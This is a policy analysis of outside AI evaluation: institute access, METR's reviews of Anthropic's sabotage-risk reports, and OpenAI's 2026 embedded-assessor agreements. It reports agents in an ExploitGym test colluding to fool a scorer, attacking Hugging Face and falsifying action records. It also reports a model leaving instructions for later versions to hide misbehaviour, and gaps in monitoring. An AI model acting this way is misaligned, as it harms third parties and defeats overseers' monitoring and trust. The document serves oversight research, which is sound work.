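Scale's announcement of the arrangement included no rule for a change of ownership, though the US institute could hardly have foreseen the purchase. The concern doesn't depend on anyone at Scale having behaved badly. A government could require its evaluators to report any change of ownership, and could suspend their authority until it has reviewed the new ties. A company can't buy a public institute, which is one reason to pay for some testing capacity inside government even when a contractor would be cheaper.

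### What consent has bought

Developers have given the institutes access that no law required, which is a good reply to complaints that the institutes lack power. In March 2025 UK AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, told a standards conference that companies submit their models because they want to know about problems (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). That September, MLex found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with the British and American institutes without a legal duty to. In July 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system on similar grounds, telling Parliament that UK AISI already had early access to all three companies' recent main models, though he did not rule out legislation.

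Voluntary cooperation has produced more access than the Bletchley statement promised. In under three years, UK AISI went from early cooperation with one company to agreements with four, and developers have disabled classifiers for government testers and shared confidential details of their safeguards. A legal minimum written in 2023 might well have required less, and companies might have provided only that minimum.

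Ilott's explanation also implies that voluntary access will be poor where developers gain little from it. Developers benefit when a skilled team finds holes in their safeguards before criminals do, and they have given the institutes the most confidential help in this area. They gain less from letting a government study how they train their models, which is likely to embarrass them and expose trade secrets, and they have given UK AISI little or nothing there. A company in a hurry to launch will also see less benefit in a test that might delay it, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

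## What happened when private evaluators examined companies from inside?

Private evaluators also needed developers' consent, which at first brought them little access or influence. METR later described its earliest evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, as "informal pilots" or research collaborations, and denied that they were audits, as some people had thought. It had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect a release. The team, which then belonged to a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and never got the final version, which could handle longer inputs. METR said proper outside evaluation would need formal arrangements and commitments on access.

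### Reviewing Anthropic's own case

METR had much better access by October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy, and released it with separate reviews by its own staff and METR.

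For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, a draft of the internal review and samples of its test data. Key employees also gave interviews. METR could ask follow-up questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which gave readers an outside opinion on whether the missing passages mattered. METR compared the two versions and judged the cuts to be small, clearly marked and reasonable. Its own conclusions relied on one redacted argument, about how far the newer models' abilities exceeded those of earlier ones, so it asked for a summary of that argument. Anthropic then described in the public version what kind of evidence it had shared.

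Anthropic also changed its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might act on a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything about it in its chain of thought, so reading the chain of thought was less reassuring than Anthropic claimed.

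METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability. METR was also unsure whether Anthropic's tests would expose a model that was hiding its goals. It said its confidence in its conclusion rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that a team reviewing a model before release wouldn't have.

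Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for this review, and not all the answers helped its case. Its scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks, but staff had done a basic check of those by hand. This and other details persuaded METR to downgrade an issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model's true score was probably lower than the published one, which readers would have had no reason to doubt from the public report alone. METR therefore worried slightly less about that ability, but slightly more that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected faults.

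Readers have to trust METR about these exchanges. It says private correspondence resolved one objection, but it doesn't reveal what Anthropic said, and it didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published the information. METR (2026) does help readers somewhat by publishing its reviews of both the February and March versions of Anthropic's report, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ.

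In both years METR reviewed an argument that Anthropic had written. It could point out weak reasoning, but it wasn't building its own case from scratch, so it could easily miss a danger that Anthropic had never considered.

### Four companies and one report

METR built its own case in the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought. They also gave it non-public information about those models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and the pace of progress. Because METR was assessing the companies rather than a particular launch, it could examine models that staff were already using but the public couldn't use.

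METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. METR sent each company a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments.

A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. This may have been necessary to get four competitors to join an untried exercise. But a company with alarming evidence had the most reason to leave, and readers can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't easily tell which had the weakest safeguards.

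The report's main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. It didn't think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months.

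METR could base much of the alarming half of this conclusion on public information and its own tests, in which it had caught agents cheating. Agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, and on hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions. The companies' private incident reports added to this evidence.

The reassuring half depended more on inside evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so anyone monitoring that text would probably notice a complicated plot. To reach this conclusion, METR relied on information about each model's architecture and on the companies' word that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR says this depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier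 projects had needed. METR's *Updates* record that outside researchers also spent weeks at Anthropic and OpenAI stress-testing the companies' internal monitoring.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Each agent had to attack a target program through one particular flaw. The test's designers estimated that this was impossible for around 30% to 40% of the targets. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used.

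METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. Within hours they worked out the answers the test expected. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for getting an answer the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

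Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part on the grounds that it was malicious. The researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some agents ran experiments that might help the others, sacrificing their own chance of passing. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though every case the researchers found was a small, obvious trial.

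About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it never meant to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the shared software store on 26 June, the day METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Three visits to OpenAI

On 28 July METR published its view of what an outside investigation of such an incident should cover, including whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months. The next day METR agreed with OpenAI on an investigation that would cover seven questions in two days.

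Six of the questions resembled METR's own. They covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, visited OpenAI's offices three times, for six days in all, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

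| Visit | Records OpenAI provided | How complete the transcripts were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 selected transcripts and, late on the last day, the full contents of the message board | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same records, with explanations of how staff had put them together | About 30% of the agents' activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts found by a simple search, some of them already in the first set | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

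METR explains that the researchers found the gap on the second visit, when they took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. It also tried to trace about 300 messages about the attack and succeeded with only a quarter of them, though it probably missed a few. On the third visit, the researchers took another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them.

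The extra transcripts changed the researchers' account as well as adding detail. The researchers didn't discover until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that a word they had taken for a phase of some project was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others.

An outsider who received only the first 285 transcripts could have written a coherent account of the attack without knowing that most of it was missing. The researchers noticed because they had two records to compare and could ask OpenAI's staff how the transcripts had been chosen. They might in principle have done this from their own offices, but OpenAI made the records available only on its premises.

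There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to hide the missing transcripts. Its own investigation was still under way, and it confirmed the gap with a larger sample than the researchers had used. Before the second visit, the researchers asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take substantial time. It provided the fuller set only after a second draft warned that the existing transcripts held a minority of the relevant activity. The right to publish that warning may have given the researchers some leverage, though OpenAI might have gone on collecting the data anyway.

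### What the investigators couldn't examine

The researchers never got to question the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant outside researchers couldn't rerun the situation with small changes to see what had triggered the agents' behavior.

The researchers also had far too much to read, because most transcripts were extremely long and many ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, which METR lists as a serious limitation. The copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The researchers saw no specific case of the copies lying, but weren't confident they would have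 caught one.

The agreed scope probably kept more from the public than these practical problems did. By OpenAI's account, the agents caused an outage in the software store on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July and allowed the experiments to restart the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents were leaving messages for each other again. This raises the question of whether OpenAI should have restarted so soon, but the scope excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the origins of the behaviour in training and whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern.

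OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they had to paraphrase others. They were able to state on the first page that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

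### The effect on the wording

OpenAI commented on more than redactions, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR acknowledges in a footnote that the researchers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims, and they praise OpenAI for being forthcoming and for bringing them in during its own investigation.

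Their defence is fairly convincing on the main facts. According to the published report, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company the same week OpenAI restarted its experiments, and none was found to have warned a human. A team badly afraid of losing its access would hardly have published that. The influence more likely affected emphasis, which readers can't check without seeing the drafts.

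Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one in a personal essay. The joint report is more restrained. The relationship with OpenAI might explain this, but three authors answering seven factual questions would probably sound more restrained than one author giving her opinion anyway.

The researchers had reason to worry beyond self-interest, since the public would learn less if a harsh report led the next developer to investigate alone. But this reasoning favours softer wording in every report, and it is most persuasive after the worst incidents, when a developer has the most to lose by letting outsiders in. OpenAI could have refused outsiders access this time. The attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting, according to Goyal and colleagues, and the three researchers' six days in OpenAI's offices were the only outside investigation.

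## What do the embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026 grant and withhold?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to negotiate their access to OpenAI one visit at a time. On 12 September 2026, a few weeks after their last visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more lasting arrangement. In an essay calling for slower AI development, he pledged to have outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

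Other technology companies supported the idea. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations shouldn't control oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. At the end of September, President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document with four safety measures. One measure encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC (2026).

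The accord doesn't specify what the evaluator should see or who decides what it publishes, so a company could comply with it and still give evaluators much less than Altman had promised. This mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its new agreements with evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge when it did so.

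### What the evaluators wanted

People who might work as embedded evaluators published their own terms on 18 September in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it, and by October it had more than 200 signatures, including that of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions.

Evaluators should have full editorial control and declare their conflicts of interest. No leading AI company should own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board. The company shouldn't retaliate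 against them for unflattering conclusions, and their funding should continue whatever they conclude. They should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories accepted that companies would redact some material, but they wanted a time limit on the process and redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. That list is broad enough to cover most objections a company could make, so even the evaluators' own terms would leave room for disputes over what to redact.

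### Anthropic chooses Faculty

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would be its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, with access "comparable to an employee's". This access should let evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. But Anthropic said many details were still undecided and no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

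Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic said the urgency of the work justified this, and that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

The signatories' conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings, but they prohibit other significant business between the two. If Accenture's arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools counts as significant, Accenture fails the first condition. If it wrote a harsh report, it could lose a valuable commercial partner as well as an evaluation contract.

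Anthropic's deal with Accenture is not exclusive, and Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. It was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits about trying "elements" of embedded evaluation at their own expense. In November, though, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* still described OpenAI as apparently the first company to put the idea into practice.

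### The negotiations in October

The public promises were more generous than the companies' first offers. Two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would learn trade secrets and take them to rivals. One of the sources said the companies were discussing whether to have their employees observe the evaluators at work. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

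Both proposals could make evaluations worse, though the fear behind them is reasonable. An employee is unlikely to volunteer bad news in front of a colleague who is there to watch. A ban on serving two companies would also tie up scarce evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, as CNBC noted. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR couldn't be embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and nobody could easily compare their practices from inside. A ban that applied only to individual researchers would do less harm and still keep one person from carrying secrets between companies each week.

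Someone else with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, how much computing power a new training method saves is both a trade secret and evidence of how soon more dangerous models will arrive.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October, so the criticism and Anthropic's reply may describe the talks at different times.

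Anthropic also explained that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it.

Anthropic's rule makes some sense, because a newcomer is more likely to misunderstand a system or to publish a secret without recognising it. But Anthropic could correct errors and redact secrets without a right to approve the whole report. The rule also gives a new firm a reason to please Anthropic until it has earned better terms, which is the kind of favour that worried Tirole. If Faculty counts as a new firm, its first reports will need Anthropic's approval.

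### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, which evaluates AI models for risks; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Shortly before, California had sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the attorney general said showed a "loss of control". The table is based on OpenAI's outline of the work, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and by Mowshowitz, with details from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

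| Assessor | Main question | Access | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two public reports |
| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run did its own tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Reports to follow |
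| Transluce | What do OpenAI's own alignment tests leave out? | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Reports to follow |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. METR, which refuses company money, has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI on a second assessment. That assessment will test how well OpenAI monitors its models.

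These agreements give outsiders evidence about training that even UK AISI lacked as of May. Apollo can query partly trained models, see the rewards and available reasoning from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and read records of what OpenAI changed during training. This covers much of what Apollo had asked for when it proposed assessing training runs.

OpenAI's own findings show why outsiders want this evidence. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found while training GPT-5.6 Sol that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. A tester who received only the finished model might never see those instructions. According to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, thinks an outsider needs the training data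 and logs to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on tests of whether it resists being shut down.

Goodfire's agreement differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's staff and its aims include debugging OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as a fourth independent opinion.

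### Where the assessors may look

Each agreement has a scope, which sets the questions an assessor may pursue and the material it may use. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable.

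METR's access covers only the models and periods relevant to the claims it is assessing. Its first assessment covers a single training run, though within that run METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments.

A small team needs a limited scope, and four definite claims are easier to check than a general question about safety. However, the assessment may not cover faults in other models or other months. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement-learning run for METR, so it is less likely to have picked an easy case. But Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. METR had written that evaluators would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools.

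OpenAI can also refuse material within the scope. In Apollo's case, it may refuse because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property, but it agreed not to hide data merely because it might be unfavourable. Apollo may have difficulty telling whether a refusal was for a permitted reason, since it can't inspect the material it didn't get.

The rules for evaluators working on site can be strict. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

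The two researchers still found several new weaknesses in three weeks. Agents could have exploited one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The researchers also found a way that OpenAI's Codex agents, which write software, might escape their security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, although METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. The pilot suggests that testers can find serious faults under close supervision, at least when the faults are in code they can read. Supervision would probably hamper them more if they were looking for faults that only the staff knew about.

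### Whom they may talk to

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, too, may speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved.

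An approved list of employees directs assessors to people who know the subject, protects engineers' time and keeps staff from casually discussing unrelated secrets. It also protects the employees on it, who can show that they had permission to talk. But the people most worried about a project may not be the ones its managers would choose to explain it. Most of the list's benefits would remain if assessors could add names and OpenAI could object only for stated reasons.

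### Attestation and redaction

Apollo can publish what it learns in an approved conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A careful investigator would want corroboration anyway, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story. Unusually, the company being assessed is one of the two sources of corroboration. A formal attestation may make OpenAI answerable for a false statement, but readers still can't see the evidence.

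OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

These terms are better than those of the summer pilot. In the pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. This seems inconsistent with what OpenAI told Reuters about its standard practice. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future.

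Companies can also give a safety reason for secrecy. Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would also give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks that worried METR worse. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. (That review began before Anthropic's embedded programme and is separate from it.)

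McCandlish's argument is plausible, but it would apply to almost any good evidence about why AI research is speeding up, so the most important findings would be the hardest to publish. METR conceded that readers had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Letting a second outside team read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions would mean that the public, though still reliant on evaluators, no longer had to trust just one.

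### Disputes and conflicts of interest

An assessor and a developer may disagree about whether an embarrassing passage is also confidential. Under the terms Apollo has described, its remedy is to tell readers how the disagreement affected its conclusions. This puts some pressure on OpenAI, because a visible gap in a report makes readers suspicious, but it doesn't get the missing evidence published. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories wanted evaluators to be able to take concerns to the company's board, which would at least involve people above the managers in the dispute. They didn't ask for an outside arbiter, who could read the disputed passage in confidence and rule on it.

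OpenAI said in September that companies and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest. According to Mowshowitz, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. OpenAI's recent interest in buying its assessor is worth disclosing, even though the purchase didn't happen and Goodfire's refusal may be a sign of independence. AFP reported that critics of METR, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have pointed to its links with Anthropic's investors and staff.

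Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict but doesn't remove it. A cooling-off period would go further by making an assessor wait some months after an assignment before taking a job at the company she assessed or one of its competitors. The wait before joining the assessed company would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. The wait before joining a competitor would address the companies' fear of leaks better than a ban on serving two companies at once, since an assessor who learns a secret still knows it after the assignment ends. But fewer specialists might agree to do the work unless someone pays them during the wait. The signatories' five conditions don't include a cooling-off period.

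### How an employee's warning could reach the public

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo assessor in the lunch queue that a monitoring system failed for three days in September, while staff were using an unreleased model. This hypothetical failure would bear on Apollo's third claim, because if nobody was monitoring the model on those days, the absence of recorded misbehaviour would be weaker evidence that it behaved well.

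If an engineer who isn't on the approved list wants to talk to an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before asking her for details. OpenAI may approve the conversation, but it will probably learn who she is. An engineer who knows this may decide to say nothing.

If OpenAI approves, she can explain what happened, and Apollo then has to confirm her account. The easiest way would be to find a three-day gap in the monitoring records. Apollo can look for that gap only if the agreement covers that model and that part of September. If it doesn't, Apollo can ask for the extra records, but OpenAI may refuse because they are outside the scope or could reveal a security weakness.

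Without the records, Apollo needs an attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI confirms that the monitoring failed, Apollo can report the failure, though OpenAI may still ask it to redact confidential details, such as how the monitoring system works. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and state its conclusion about internal use with less confidence. Readers would then know that information was missing, but they might not learn that the monitoring had failed.

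Even if Apollo can never quote the tip, its team can use it to decide where to look, and might find the same gap in another log or another system that repeatedly failed. In terms of the earlier worked example, talking to staff can raise p a good deal while the publication rules keep q low. The rules also give OpenAI some reason to confirm a minor fault, since a published refusal might look worse than the fault. That incentive is weakest for a serious fault, which could damage the company more than any refusal.

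### The dismissal of three researchers

The engineer also has to feel safe enough to speak. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. In a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he said he believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.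 He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. They said the firings had nothing to do with the three raising safety concerns, and that many OpenAI researchers worked productively with outside organisations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* also reports that OpenAI declined to argue the case in public because it generally keeps employment matters private.

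Outsiders can't decide between these accounts from what the two sides have published. Both could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief an outside team might share more than company policy allows, and a company annoyed by his criticism might enforce that policy more strictly against him. OpenAI could settle more of the dispute by giving its evidence to a neutral reviewer, if the three former employees agreed.

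The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders, whichever side is right. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, warning of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Balesni said some colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand evidence from a person with a grievance, but the fear would be understandable. If an official contact can lose his job over how he spoke to an evaluator, other employees can't assume that being on an approved list will protect them. They would need written rules on what they may share and a promise that the company won't punish honest mistakes. OpenAI said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

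The AI Evaluator Forum's fourth condition doesn't cover this problem, because it protects evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them. The dismissed researchers Korbak and Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and about five weeks later OpenAI announced the new agreement with METR.

### Less than an employee's access

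Critics said the November agreements were much narrower than the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each one different terms.

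Access to Slack is a good test of what "employee-like" means. An ordinary employee can search old discussions to find out when people first noticed a problem and what they did about it. Staff wrote those messages for each other, so they may be franker than an interview, but they can also mislead. In its November report on Anthropic, METR considered informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and treated the answers as very weak evidence. OpenAI would have good reason to withhold channels about customers or personnel, but this doesn't explain withholding the channels in which staff discuss the training run that METR is assessing.

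OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

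The reply is right that the field has no agreed standard, but evaluators had published their minimum conditions two months before, and OpenAI could have adopted more of them or explained why it wouldn't. Three people from Transluce, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity, and Transluce then accepted an agreement that falls short of it. Transluce may reasonably have decided that limited access now was worth more than better access later, and an organisation that refuses every imperfect offer learns nothing that requires inside access. Its acceptance suggests that evaluators have little power to insist on their own minimum conditions.

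Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily and the partners were credible, but he concluded that they didn't meet Altman's commitment. Apollo similarly calls its own pilot an ambitious first step, but maintains that a fully independent assessment needs an employee's level of access, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. It also considers OpenAI's permission to publish the terms and limits of the work essential to the deal.

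Because those terms are public, outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to deepen access. OpenAI has set out what Apollo will receive in the first of two stages, and it describes METR's single training run as a first phase. If Apollo can read internal messages or talk to employees it chooses in the second stage, the November limits will look like the caution of a company trying something new. If several months pass without a leak, fear of leaks will be a weaker reason for keeping those limits.

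## How can testers use secret material without being able to take it away?

Structured access means technical and contractual arrangements that let testers use sensitive material without holding a copy. OpenAI uses a simple form of it when it keeps evaluators' laptops on its premises. Other forms work remotely, and in the newest one the developer and the tester can't read each other's files. If these methods work well, fear of leaks becomes a weaker reason to refuse deep access.

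### Testers have secrets too

Most proposals for secure testing aim to protect the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that testers need protection too. Like UK AISI, they worry that a developer that sees the test questions may train on them, even by accident. The model's next score would then be a poor measure of how it handles new problems. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous if they leak.

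A tester may want to hide her methods too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that detected the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout.

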